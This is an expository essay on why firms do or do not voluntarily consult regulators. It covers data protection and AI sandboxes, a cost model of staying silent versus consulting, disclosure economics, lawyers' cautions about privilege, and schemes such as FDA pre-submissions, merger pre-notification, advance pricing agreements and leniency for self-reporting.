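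All three authorities also enforce the GDPR or its British version. Organisations apply to their sandboxes rather than for prior consultation partly because the authorities have offered some reassurance about enforcement. National Technology News' *ICO selects 10 data projects for sandbox* described "some comfort from enforcement action" for British participants. Norwegian firms must still obey the law, as Dresner and Linkomies point out in *Norway’s DPA encourages and invites sandbox applications*, but DataEthics' *Sandbox for responsible artificial intelligence* says the authority does not intend to take corrective action while a project is in development. This is well short of a safe harbour, but a firm that consults under Article 36 gets no such assurance.

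Participants also get months of free expert help. Eight of the ICO's 14 participants answered a survey on the results, and nearly all of them reported significant savings, such as on lawyers and consultants. Two estimated savings of between £100,000 and £499,999. The estimates come from satisfied participants, and six did not answer, but even the lower estimates of £20,000 to £49,999 would matter to a small company or a charity.

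How the firm has to present its plan may matter more than either of these differences. A firm enters prior consultation by stating that its plan carries a high risk that it cannot remove. To join a sandbox, it presents the plan as innovative and useful to the public, and the regulator then announces that the firm has been chosen. The legal questions may be much the same, but a manager would far rather explain joining a sandbox to the board.

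Firms that join a sandbox give up some secrecy. The ICO publishes a report on each project when it ends. Datatilsynet offers its guidance "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made", so that other firms can learn from them. Rivals may also benefit from financial sandboxes. Hellmann and colleagues found that after a company entered the FCA's sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and other start-ups there raised more money. They suggest that newcomers copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. This is good for the industry, but it gives a firm with a valuable secret some reason to let a competitor go first.

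### Schemes with few takers

Firms may not apply even when a regulator promises leniency. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for products such as loans and credit cards, began offering no-action letters. A firm could describe a new product and ask for a statement that the bureau's staff did not intend to recommend action against it. By the end of 2018 the bureau had issued one, to the online lender Upstart. When it proposed a new policy that December, the bureau concluded that firms had too little reason to apply because the process was too demanding and the relief too limited. It relaxed the terms in 2019 and withdrew the policy in 2022.

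American states have had a related problem with their financial sandboxes, which began with Arizona's in 2018. A state can suspend its own licensing rules for a lender, but the lender must still obey federal consumer law and get permission from other states before expanding into them. By contrast, an FCA test can lead to a licence for the whole United Kingdom.

The UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes what businesses can expect* describes planned trials under modified rules, which ministers could make permanent through legislation if the evidence showed that the changes were safe. Such trials would appeal to firms whose products are currently illegal, because advice about the existing rules is of little use to them.

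### The EU's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies much firmer protection. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other member states, where companies can develop and test AI systems before putting them on the market. If a company keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as the GDPR, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on how to comply.

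Suppose a company is testing software that ranks job applicants. The authority approves its method of checking for bias and the company follows the guidance, but the software still breaks the Act. The company pays no fine, though it would lose this protection if it ignored the guidance. It remains liable under EU and national law if the trial harms an applicant. The authority can also suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

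At the end of the sandbox, the company receives a report on its work there, which it can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. For developers of high-risk systems, this could matter more than the protection from fines, since they must show compliance before they can sell those systems. Much the same prospect attracted the FCA's applicants.

Few companies have been able to try the national AI sandboxes. Countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to set them up, and amendments agreed that year moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Spain started early and chose twelve AI systems for its first round in 2025.

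### Utah and Texas

Two American states have their own AI schemes. Utah's AI office, created by a 2024 law, can sign agreements that reduce the penalties a company would face under state law during a trial, or give it time to correct a breach before it is penalised. ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, signed the first agreement. Doctronic, a start-up whose system renews prescriptions, signed a later one. In Texas, a law in force since January 2026 allows companies to test AI systems for up to 36 months, and the state may not punish them for breaking a rule that the scheme has waived. Federal law still applies in both states.

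Utah's first two participants matched the usual description of firms that join sandboxes. Both were young health care companies, and the rules on who may treat a patient were an obstacle to selling their products at all.

### Where are the large firms?

Large companies rarely apply to the FCA's sandbox. By April 2019, they had made 29 of 376 applications, or about 8%. Over roughly ten years, established firms made 6% of payments applications to the sandbox and Innovation Pathways combined. The obvious explanation is that banks have their own lawyers and can contact the regulator directly.

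The FCA's entry rules contribute to this pattern. Having a dedicated FCA supervisor or significant compliance staff counts against an applicant, because such a firm is less likely to need the help. Most large banks have both. These published criteria discourage established firms, even though the FCA wants more of them to use its testing services in 2026 and 2027, particularly in wholesale markets and general insurance, and says it welcomes firms of every size.

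Some large firms also take part. HSBC and Lloyds were in the first cohort of the FCA's sandbox (Ellis, *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*), and five of the 29 firms in the fourth were large, including NatWest (Finextra, *FCA welcomes firms working on crypto-assets to latest sandbox cohort*). By 2019 about half of all tests involved a partnership between a start-up and an established firm, so counting only applicants understates the role of big companies. Some large firms told the FCA that taking part had sped up their internal approvals. A bank's risk committee may be more willing to approve a trial if the regulator is supervising it.

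Data protection sandboxes have attracted large organisations too, often in groups. The ICO's 14 participants included a group of banks that wanted to share information about customers who might be involved in financial crime. The Home Office and the banks' trade association brought them in. The Betting and Gaming Council also took part, working with Bet365, William Hill, Flutter and other operators on a way to spot problem gamblers across their sites. In Norway, an alliance of almost 50 savings banks entered with the accountancy firm KPMG to ask how much data banks could share to fight money laundering, as described in Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts*.

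These organisations could all afford legal advice, but one bank's lawyers could not have settled the matter because the law was unclear and several organisations had to act together. Joining as a group also let them avoid giving an advantage to a competitor.

Legal expertise may even help a firm get into a sandbox. The smallest and least experienced firms may want the help most but be the least able to get in. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports that most participants surveyed by Deloitte and the industry body Innovate Finance found the authorisation process daunting, and that start-ups with no experience of financial regulation struggled most. In 2023/24 the FCA declined 71% of the applications it assessed for its innovation programmes, according to its *Digital and innovation* figures.

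The common claim about sandboxes is about half right. Small firms dominate the FCA's scheme, and they join partly for funding and credibility, but the need for a licence looks at least as important. Large firms join less often, but they do when the law is unclear to everyone or when a smaller partner has the product.

The FCA has also had very few applications from pension providers and asset managers, despite approaching them. It suggested that these firms might be innovating less, or mainly improving back-office systems that don't need a sandbox.

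The riskiest projects are also likely to be missing from sandboxes, whatever the size of the firm. The FCA marks an applicant down if its safeguards look inadequate or its product might harm consumers or markets. A firm that admitted to a serious risk it could not remove, as firms must in a prior consultation, would probably be rejected.

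## What does a firm weigh before approaching a regulator?

Firms that apply to a sandbox usually want something only the regulator can give, such as a licence. A firm that needs no licence can either launch on schedule and hope nobody finds a problem, or show the regulator its plan and accept the delay. Simple arithmetic suggests that a firm often loses much less by keeping quiet, even if it suspects its plan is flawed.

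### The arithmetic

Let q be the chance that the plan has a problem the regulator would act on, and r the chance that the regulator would spot the problem if consulted. D is the cost of preparing the papers and waiting for an answer, and L is the cost of the changes the regulator would impose before launch. p is the chance that someone detects the problem after launch, and F is what detection would cost the firm.

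A silent firm pays only if there is a problem and someone detects it, so its expected cost is qpF. A firm that consults always pays D. It also pays L if there is a problem and the regulator spots it, and it still risks F if the regulator misses it. Consulting is therefore the cheaper choice only if

qpF > D + qrL + q(1 − r)pF

An invented company has a plan with a 20% chance of a serious problem, and the regulator would spot nine in ten such problems. Consulting would cost £0.2m in preparation and delay, plus £2m for changes if the regulator found a problem. A problem detected later would cost £10m, but the chance of later detection is only 5%. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × £10m, or £0.10m. The expected cost of consulting is £0.57m, nearly six times as much: £0.20m for preparation and delay, £0.36m for changes, and £0.01m for a problem the regulator might miss.

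Rearranging the inequality gives the detection rate at which the company would change its mind:

p > L/F + D/(qrF)

In the example, this is about 31%. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time, assuming the whole of F is a fine.

| Change to the example | Cost of silence | Cost of consulting | Consulting pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0.10m | £0.57m | 31% |
| Half fines for firms that consulted | £0.10m | £0.565m | 29% |
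| No fines for firms that consulted | £0.10m | £0.56m | 28% |
| Consultation is free and instant (D = 0) | £0.10m | £0.37m | 20% |
| Fine doubled to £20m | £0.20m | £0.58m | 16% |
| Problem less likely (q = 5%) | £0.025m | £0.29m | 64% |

A discount on fines does very little to encourage consultation, because it helps a firm only if the regulator misses a problem and someone else later finds it. The British government's abandoned plan to treat consultation as a mitigating factor would have made such a discount possible but not guaranteed. Even complete immunity lowers the threshold by only three percentage points. Faster and cheaper consultation does more, but it can't bring the threshold below L/F, which is 20% here. By consulting, a company with a flawed plan would exchange a 5% risk of losing £10m for an almost certain cost of £2m. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to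 exceed about £62m for consulting to be worthwhile.

The last row concerns a company that is fairly confident in its plan. It has even less reason to consult, since it would probably go through the preparation and delay and learn nothing. Raising q to 80% lowers the threshold to 23%, so the firms with the worst plans should be the easiest to attract, which is what a regulator would want. But at a detection rate of 5%, they stay away too.

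### What the arithmetic leaves out

Including some of the omitted factors would make consulting look worse. A regulator may demand changes to a sound plan. If it did so for one sound plan in ten, the example company's expected cost would rise by £0.16m. Consulting may also make later detection more likely, because the regulator knows where to look. If p, the probability of detection, rose to 50% for firms that had consulted, the expected cost would rise by another £0.09m.

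Other omitted factors favour consulting. The regulator's advice may reveal a problem that the firm would want to fix anyway, and repairs are often cheaper before launch than after. A small company that couldn't survive a £10m loss would pay more than the loss's expected cost to avoid it. Where consultation is a legal duty, a firm also risks a fine for failing to consult. A regulator's approval may also help the firm win customers or investors, as the FCA's applicants hoped.

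The inequality also treats the firm as one person who knows all six numbers. In practice, a product manager may bear the delay while shareholders pay the fine years later, and both are guessing at q and p. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it costs the firm money. A firm's own figures can therefore favor keeping quiet about a plan that should not go ahead.

### Asking the tax office

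American taxpayers have faced a very similar choice for decades. They can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) how it would tax a planned transaction, and they can rely on the answer if they carry out the transaction substantially as described. This gives them more assurance than a firm gets from prior consultation. Yet Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that the IRS issued only 1,436 of these rulings in 2007, while taxpayers filed 79,479 internal appeals that year.

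Givati doubts that the fee or the wait explains why the IRS issues relatively few rulings. The usual fee was $10,000 by 2007, but the IRS charged nothing before 1987 and issued relatively few rulings then too. The wait is often shorter than it looks, because an official tells the taxpayer within 21 days, where possible, how the IRS is likely to rule.

His main explanation is that asking for a ruling makes inspection more likely. The IRS audited about 1% of individual tax returns in 2007 and a slightly higher share of corporate returns. Asking for a ruling raises the chance that it will inspect the transaction to 100%. This matters less to very large companies, some of which the IRS audited almost every year, but a request still draws attention to a doubtful point that even a thorough auditor might miss.

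Another reason to avoid requesting a ruling is that specialists in the national office write the rulings, while less expert staff in district offices carry out the audits. A taxpayer would rather deal with the less expert official, since it can appeal a mistake that costs it money and keep quiet about one that saves it money. A taxpayer that expects a refusal can withdraw its request, but asking is still risky because the IRS then tells the officials who would examine its return.

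Givati inferred these motives from taxpayers' incentives and did not ask taxpayers about them. His comparison with appeals is also rough. Many appeals depend on facts that no advance ruling could have settled, and because the IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed, one ruling can save many other taxpayers from having to ask. Still, the case suggests that binding advice may not be enough to attract people when the alternative is a 1% chance of inspection.

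### Why silence doesn't give a firm away

Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that firms should come forward without any threat of punishment. Under certain conditions, all but the worst firms disclose because people treat silence as bad news. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, trace this research to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom (1981).

Suppose five companies are worth £1m, £2m, £3m, £4m and £5m. Each knows its own value and can prove it at no cost, but investors know only the range. If all five stay silent, investors will pay the average, £3m, for any of them. The two best companies therefore show their accounts. Investors now know that a silent company is worth £2m on average, so the £3m company shows its accounts too. The average falls to £1.5m, and the £2m company follows. Investors can then infer that the one company still silent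 is worth £1m.

A data protection authority cannot treat every firm that has not consulted it as a danger, and two classic papers help to explain why.

Verrecchia (1983) considered what happens when disclosure is costly. If proving its value cost each company £1.2m, the two most valuable would still do it. The £3m company would not, because disclosing would leave it with £1.8m, while staying silent with the two below it would get it £2m. Since the silent companies differ in value, investors can't assume the worst of each one. In prior consultation, the equivalent of the £1.2m is the paperwork and the weeks of delay.

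Dye (1985) looked at audiences that cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is again free, but half of the companies at each value have no accounts to show. A silent company might be hiding bad figures or might have none, so investors value it at about £2.57m. A company that knows it is worth £1m or £2m does better by keeping quiet. Data protection authorities are in a similar position but know far less, because they usually don't know that a plan exists. A firm that has not consulted may have a dangerous project, a safe one, or no project.

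The unravelling argument also assumes that firms are rewarded for disclosing good news. Investors pay more for a company that proves its worth, but a regulator can't offer a similar reward to a firm with a safe plan, and the public rarely learns about prior consultations. This helps explain why sandboxes, which announce their participants, attract confident firms and prior consultation doesn't. Unravelling should also be stronger when only a few companies have a product on the way and everybody knows which ones, because their silence is easier to notice.

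### Volunteering to keep a rule away

Firms may also volunteer information in the hope of avoiding a law that would force them to disclose it. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) models this with two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm decides how accurate its reports will be before it knows what they will contain. A regulator can impose full disclosure, but making and enforcing the rule costs money, so the regulator imposes it only if investors would gain more than the rule costs.

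Firms can therefore avoid a disclosure rule by voluntarily disclosing enough that the rule is no longer worth its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that full disclosure would be worth £10m to investors and the rule would cost £4m to enforce. If the firms' voluntary disclosure already gives investors £6m of that benefit, the regulator gains nothing by imposing the rule. In most of the cases that Suijs and Wielhouwer examined, firms disclose just enough to prevent the rule. They have to disclose more when the rule costs less to enforce.

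When regulation is cheap, the two firms can no longer prevent it by disclosing the same amount. One has to disclose more than the other, though both benefit from avoiding the rule. Each firm would usually prefer the other to disclose more, so they may fail to prevent regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer mention hedge funds as an industry that failed in this way. A former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned the funds in 2007 that rules were coming, but they did not disclose enough to prevent new laws in the United States and Europe. Companies reported more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the SEC was threatening to act, but the reports remained inadequate and further rules followed in 1996.

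The model concerns reports to investors, so it applies only loosely to confidential talks with a regulator. But it suggests that the inequality should also include the value to a firm of making a compulsory scheme less likely. For one of the many thousands of organisations that handle personal data, that value is close to zero, because its behaviour won't change the law. The value could be large in an industry with four or five leading firms.

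Tougher enforcement makes silence riskier by raising p, but its effect on how many firms come forward is more complicated in Franke and Simons's model. In the model, firms worth less than a set amount must disclose their value and the rest may choose. Some firms have no information to give, so investors can't be sure what silence means. The worst firms obey the rule because a regulator would probably catch them if they didn't. The best disclose voluntarily to set themselves apart, and those in the middle say nothing, some of them illegally.

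When enforcement gets stronger, more bad firms make the disclosures the rules require. The firms that stay silent are then better on average, so investors judge silence less harshly, and some good firms no longer find it worthwhile to disclose voluntarily. Voluntary disclosure can fall by more than compulsory disclosure rises, so that fewer firms disclose in total. Investors still value firms more accurately on average.

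Franke and Simons also found that raising the chance of detection does more for compliance than raising the penalty. It follows from their equations that if the penalty equals the firm's illegal gain, a firm obeys only when its chance of being caught is above one half. A penalty of three times the gain lowers the required chance to one quarter. Firms just over the legal threshold are the least likely to be caught, so those are the firms that disobey. This resembles the suspicion that firms rate their residual risk just below the level that would oblige them to consult.

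The crowding-out effect probably matters less for consultation than for investor reports, because it depends on an audience that rewards good news. It is still a reason not to judge a scheme only by how many firms use it. After a crackdown, an authority might hear from more firms with serious problems and fewer that want to show how careful they are, and the total could fall.

### What insiders told Parrillo

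These models assume that firms calculate, and an executive at a drug manufacturer said that hers does. She told Parrillo (2019) that the company multiplies the probability of enforcement by the damage enforcement would do, and weighs the result against the benefits of going its own way. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* draws on interviews with 135 people about American federal agencies.

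Parrillo wanted to know why firms follow guidance, which agencies publish to explain how they read the law, even when it isn't legally binding. He held his interviews between September 2016 and July 2017, and most lasted an hour or more. They covered eight fields of regulation, including medicines, the environment, banking and workplace safety. About half of the interviewees worked in industry and a quarter were agency officials; most of the rest came from campaign groups and unions. He found them by asking well-connected people for names, then asking the people they named for more. This is a sensible way to reach insiders, but it doesn't give a representative sample, and few of the interviewees spoke for small firms.

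Following guidance also differs from consulting, because a firm can follow guidance without telling anyone what it is planning. A former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that some companies did so partly to escape the agency's scrutiny. The interviews are still useful because they show what makes a firm care about an agency's wishes when the law doesn't oblige it to.

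The need for approval had the most obvious effect. Drug companies follow the FDA's guidance closely because they cannot sell a medicine without its consent. They also write to the agency and meet its staff before applying, since a trial that the FDA later rejects could waste $100 million. In terms of the inequality, silence now carries a large loss, because a company that stays silent has no product to sell. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that pesticide makers do whatever the office asks before a product is registered, but that this changes quickly afterwards. The EPA can then cancel the registration only through a long procedure, and the manufacturer can politely refuse its requests.

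Firms also weigh how much a slow decision would hurt them. Carmakers can't ship a new model until the EPA certifies its exhaust emissions, and a wait of a year or two could put them behind a competitor, so they do as the agency says. A paper mill must renew its emissions permit every five years, but a delay doesn't hurt it if it applies on time, because the old permit stays valid until the EPA decides. A former senior EPA official told Parrillo that mills push back much harder than carmakers.

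Banks follow guidance mainly to stay on good terms with their examiners. Several agencies may examine the same bank, so a team typically arrives about once a year and stays for weeks. The rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some of them, and each wants an examiner who will treat a breach as an honest mistake. One interviewee, a former consultant in consumer finance, estimated that a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million would not justify annoying the regulator, but one worth $100 million might.

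A bank in that position has a high p whatever it does, so it gives up little secrecy by showing the examiner a plan early. Hiding the plan could damage a relationship the bank depends on. A start-up that may never hear from a regulator has no such relationship to protect.

Interviewees disagreed about whether agencies reward friendly firms. Several said that companies exaggerate the danger of upsetting the FDA, because the scientists who assess a medicine look at the data and may not know about a dispute with another part of the agency. But Parrillo cites Christopher Decker's study of environmental permits in six states between 1990 and 1998, which found that companies with cleaner records got their permits sooner. A company that expects resentment may be cautious about approaching a regulator even if the official would not have minded.

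Parrillo also found that the decision depends on who in the firm makes it. Drug and device companies have regulatory affairs departments, often staffed by scientists, whose job is to maintain good relations with the FDA. A lawyer who had worked there said that these staff see a disagreement with the agency as a failure, while lawyers see argument as a normal way to settle things. The chief regulatory officer of Becton Dickinson, a large medical device maker, had taken lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years.

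Many other industries, especially banking and health care, now employ compliance officers, whose numbers grew after federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes in 1991. Many of these officers are not lawyers and care little whether an instruction is legally binding. A company that lets such officers decide whether to consult its regulator will probably do so more readily than one that leaves the decision to the product team or the lawyers, though Parrillo did not test this. He notes that little public information exists about how much power compliance officers have.

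Workplace safety, where all of these pressures are weak, supports the arithmetic most clearly. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves nothing in advance. Interviewees estimated that it had enough inspectors to visit each employer once every 70 to 140 years, and officials at the campaign group Public Citizen said that fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. An employer that has a 1% chance of being inspected each year, and would be fined $5,000 if it were, faces an expected fine of $50 a year, not counting the cost of fixing the hazard. A former OSHA manager said that the average builder or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Big companies with their own safety staff followed it much more.

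Mine safety is a useful comparison. A federal agency other than OSHA inspects each mine four times a year. A former official who had worked at both agencies said that mine operators know their inspectors personally and get constant guidance from them, while most employers never meet anyone from OSHA. Nobody has good data on how many employers follow OSHA's guidance, so this comparison is based on informed impressions. But it suggests that regular contact makes further contact normal.

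Large penalties can also change behaviour if firms believe the agency will use them. The US health department can exclude a hospital or clinic from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for older people, which would put many out of business. The threat is believable because the department excludes 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms from federal health programmes each year. Ordinary fines worry big companies much less. An environmental lawyer at one of the hundred largest American companies said that a civil penalty from the EPA would not matter to the company as a whole.

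Bad publicity can raise F well above the fine, but only for some kinds of harm. Parrillo cites economist Jonathan Karpoff's review of how share prices react to news of misconduct. When a company has harmed outsiders, for example by polluting a river, its market value falls by roughly what it will pay in penalties and damages. When it has deceived investors or hurt its own customers, its value often falls far more, because people become reluctant to deal with it. Misuse of customers' data might have this larger effect, which would make silence riskier than the fine alone would.

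### Why lawyers advise caution

Company lawyers tend to worry about what happens to information after the regulator has it. *Voluntary dealings with regulators* (Dickson, 2026) sets out the usual warnings for Australian farming businesses. Dickson is writing about firms that receive an informal request from a regulator, but most of her points apply more strongly to a firm that makes the first approach. She also sees advantages in cooperating, such as settling a matter before it becomes a formal investigation and explaining the commercial background in the firm's own words. She is a lawyer at a firm that sells this kind of advice, so she has some reason to present the process as delicate.

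Dickson warns that a response may alert the regulator to problems it knew nothing about. A file on a new customer database might incidentally show that the company keeps old records longer than the law allows. The inequality omits this cost, which could be substantial. If the invented company's papers carried a 2% chance of exposing an unrelated problem that would cost it £10m, the expected cost of consulting would rise by £0.2m, as much as all the preparation and delay. Dickson advises firms to answer only the question asked. That is sound advice for the firm, but a regulator trying to understand a risky plan also needs to hear about things it did not know to ask about.

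She also warns against writing new explanations for the regulator, because an opponent in a later court case may be able to demand them. A consultation consists largely of such documents. If the product later injures someone, the firm's own account of the remaining risk would help show that it knew of the danger. The law already requires the impact assessment, so a firm that follows the law has much of this in writing. Consulting adds the correspondence with the regulator, including any advice the firm chose not to take.

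Losing legal privilege is a narrower but serious danger. Privilege lets a client keep confidential advice from its lawyers out of court. In the United States, a company that voluntarily gives such advice to a government agency may no longer be able to withhold it from anyone else, including customers who are suing. Some courts have allowed "selective waiver", which lets a company share a document with the government and still withhold it from others. In a case involving a company called Diversified, a federal appeals court held that handing documents to the SEC in a private investigation was only a limited waiver, according to New York Legal Ethics' *SEC & Limited Waiver of Attorney-Client Privilege*.

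Many other courts have rejected the idea. In *Selective Waiver and Privilege in the Southern District of New York*, Lens (2011) thought the federal court in Manhattan would probably protect such documents in some circumstances, but pointed out that a company giving papers to an agency can't know where someone will later sue it. Troutman's *Production "In Confidence" to the USAO & SEC Waives Work Product* reports that even in Manhattan, a judge ruled that Credit Suisse had lost protection for the lawyers' work it gave to agencies, despite its argument that it had a confidentiality agreement with them.

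*Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty*, an article in a University of California law journal, suggests that companies may cooperate less with the government when sharing a document means losing privilege. That is plausible, but a firm can often avoid the problem by describing the facts of its plan and leaving out its lawyers' opinions. The risk is greatest when the regulator mainly wants to know why the firm believes the plan is legal.

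When a regulator uses a legal power to examine a firm's records, American courts do not treat the firm as having voluntarily waived protection for the documents it hands over, according to the New York Law Journal's *Rethinking Selective Waiver*. A firm that waits for the regulator to demand its documents may therefore keep a protection it would have lost by offering them.

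## Where do firms come forward willingly?

Medical device makers sent the FDA 4,502 formal requests for early advice in the year to September 2025, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. The ICO received 30 prior consultations in five and a half years. Device makers presumably dislike delay and awkward questions as much as other firms do, but they can't sell most of their riskier products without the FDA's permission, so they gain little by avoiding the agency.

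Firms also regularly approach some other authorities. In merger control and tax, they bring plans they can still change. In environmental, competition and criminal law, they report past breaches, usually to reduce a punishment they already risk.

### Advice before an application

A device maker can get free early advice from the FDA through a pre-submission, a written request with specific questions about a planned application or clinical trial. It might ask whether laboratory tests of a new catheter would be enough, or whether the FDA would also want results from patients. The agency replies in writing, and the firm can also ask for a meeting.

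The table compares these requests with 510(k) notifications, the most common kind of application, in which a firm shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

| Year to September | Pre-submissions | 510(k) notifications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,383 | 3,830 |
| 2021 | 3,172 | 4,084 |
| 2022 | 3,180 | 3,858 |
| 2023 | 3,911 | 3,976 |
| 2024 | 4,202 | 3,657 |
| 2025 | 4,502 | 4,151 |

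Asking first is clearly routine, since requests outnumbered 510(k) notifications in each of the last two years. These figures don't measure what share of firms ask, because a firm may send several requests about one device and some requests never lead to an application.

The FDA aims to reply within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that is sooner, and it met that target for 99% of the 2024 requests. The ICO's time limits for prior consultation are similar, so speed doesn't explain the difference between the two processes.

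The need for approval matters much more. A device maker that doesn't consult the FDA early will still have to show it evidence later, when adding a missing trial would be far more expensive. If later detection were certain for the hypothetical company in the previous section, staying silent would cost it £2m, while consulting would cost only £0.76m.

The industry also has some influence over the timetable. Firms pay fees when they apply, and the law allows the FDA to collect more if it meets certain targets, including the one for replying to pre-submissions.

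One objection is that the firm chooses the questions. A company worried about its battery could ask only about the design of its trial. The FDA can examine the battery when the company applies for approval, but an authority with no approval stage may never examine what the firm left out.

### Talking to merger officials

Firms planning a large merger in the European Union cannot complete it until the European Commission clears it. Under the Commission's best-practice guidelines, firms should contact officials at least two weeks before filing, even if the deal looks simple. They send a draft, and officials ask for whatever is missing. The formal first phase of 25 working days begins only when the filing is complete, so firms that skip these talks to save time risk delaying the review.

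The European Commission received between about 350 and 400 merger notifications a year from 2021 to 2023. It doesn't publish how many of those firms talked to it before filing, but such talks are standard practice except in the simplest cases, where it has invited firms to file directly since 2023. In difficult cases the talks can last for months. Critics say that they are voluntary only in name and that the official time limits leave out much of the wait.

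Britain is a better comparison for voluntary consultation, because firms there can generally complete a merger without telling the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). But the CMA can open an investigation up to four months after a completed deal becomes public, order the firms to keep their businesses separate in the meantime, and eventually make the buyer sell what it bought. Firms whose deal might reduce competition therefore often approach the CMA first, or send it a short paper explaining why it needn't investigate.

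The CMA formally reviews only a few dozen deals a year. The talks before a review had been averaging about 65 working days, and in 2025 the CMA set a target of 40. Firms put up with these talks partly because a merger is hard to hide. CMA staff look for deals in the news, and rivals and customers complain to them. A company that calls the CMA therefore reveals much less than one that tells a data protection authority about a database nobody has heard of.

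### Agreeing a tax method in advance

Multinational groups can make an advance pricing agreement with the IRS. It settles how a group will price transactions between its own companies, such as the fee an Irish subsidiary charges its American parent for using a patent. These prices determine how much profit each country can tax, and a dispute may involve hundreds of millions of dollars.

The IRS received 178 requests for advance pricing agreements (APAs) in 2025, up from 169 the year before (EY, *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand*, 2026). The fee for a new request is $121,600 (Crowe, *IRS 2025 APMA Report*). Agreements took a median of 41.6 months to complete, and new agreements, excluding renewals, took a median of 45.9 months (Thomson Reuters, *IRS 2025 Advance Pricing Agreement Report Released*).

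The queue for advance pricing agreements is getting longer. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026), the IRS completed 156 agreements in 2023, 142 in 2024 and 110 in 2025, when staffing at the responsible office fell from 126 to 108. The IRS had 622 cases pending at the end of 2025, which would take more than five and a half years to clear at that year's pace.

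Companies still apply because the agreement binds the IRS for several years, as long as they keep to its terms. Applying also adds little to their risk of inspection, because their internal prices are already an obvious thing for the IRS to check. This may be why they accept a wait that would make most firms give up on prior consultation.

But 178 requests is a small number, well below Givati's count of ordinary tax rulings, which are also binding. A binding answer seems to attract mainly companies that expect a large and expensive dispute anyway. A company that thinks auditors will miss its aggressive prices has little reason to apply. The delay also reduces the benefit, since an agreement meant to cover five years may arrive after four of them have passed.

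### What a confession should cost

The economics are simpler once a firm has broken the law. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an authority can get offenders to report themselves without weakening deterrence if it charges them no more than they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

Suppose a breach carries a £10m fine and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering it. A firm that stays silent faces an expected fine of £1m, so it will confess if the authority charges slightly less than that to firms that do. A firm deciding whether to break the law still faces an expected cost of about £1m, so the lower fine for confessing barely weakens deterrence. The authority no longer has to investigate the firms that came forward, and those firms pay a known amount instead of running a 10% risk of a £10m fine.

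The discount therefore has to be large. If the fine in this example were halved, a firm that confessed would still pay £5m, five times the expected cost of staying silent. A 50% discount makes confessing cheaper than silence only if the chance of detection is above 50%, and a 75% discount only if it is above 25%.

A single discount for everyone therefore attracts the wrong mix of cases. Firms whose breaches are easy to find will accept it, while firms with well-hidden breaches won't, even if those breaches do more harm.

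### Small violations at the EPA

Since the mid-1990s, the EPA has offered large penalty discounts to companies that report their own violations. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid all of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. A company that reports and corrects a violation it found some other way can get 75% off that part. In both cases the EPA may still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

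By October 1999, about 670 organisations had reported their own actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, according to the EPA. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared these cases with ones the EPA had found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. Many involved missing reports or records, whereas ordinary enforcement more often found problems such as illegal emissions.

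Firms may therefore be disclosing minor violations and withholding serious ones, but the comparison can't settle this. EPA inspectors look for serious violations, so their cases are not a representative sample of all violations. Paperwork errors may also be the most common violations and the easiest for a company's own auditors to find. And the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm, so some of the worst cases could not have qualified. Even so, the EPA could not treat a large number of disclosures as evidence that companies were revealing their most dangerous problems.

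Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures such as inspections, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This is some of the best evidence on self-reporting because it compares facilities that had the same scheme available to them. But part of the effect of inspections could arise because officials inspect facilities with more violations, which also have more to disclose.

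*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), a second study by the same two researchers, found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had reported themselves. Those facilities then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appears to have been deserved. Taxpayers who ask the IRS for a ruling, by contrast, can expect more scrutiny.

### The race among cartel members

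Members of a price-fixing cartel have another reason to confess, because one of the others might do it first. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy, only the first company to qualify escapes prosecution. The European Commission also gives full immunity only to the first. It can reduce the fines of later companies that provide useful evidence, by 30% to 50% for the second, 20% to 30% for the third, and at most 20% for the rest.

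Staying silent is considerably riskier because other members might confess. If a cartel has five members and each of the other four has a 5% chance of confessing this year, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. Officials might also find the cartel themselves. Each member knows the others are making the same calculation, which makes everyone more nervous.

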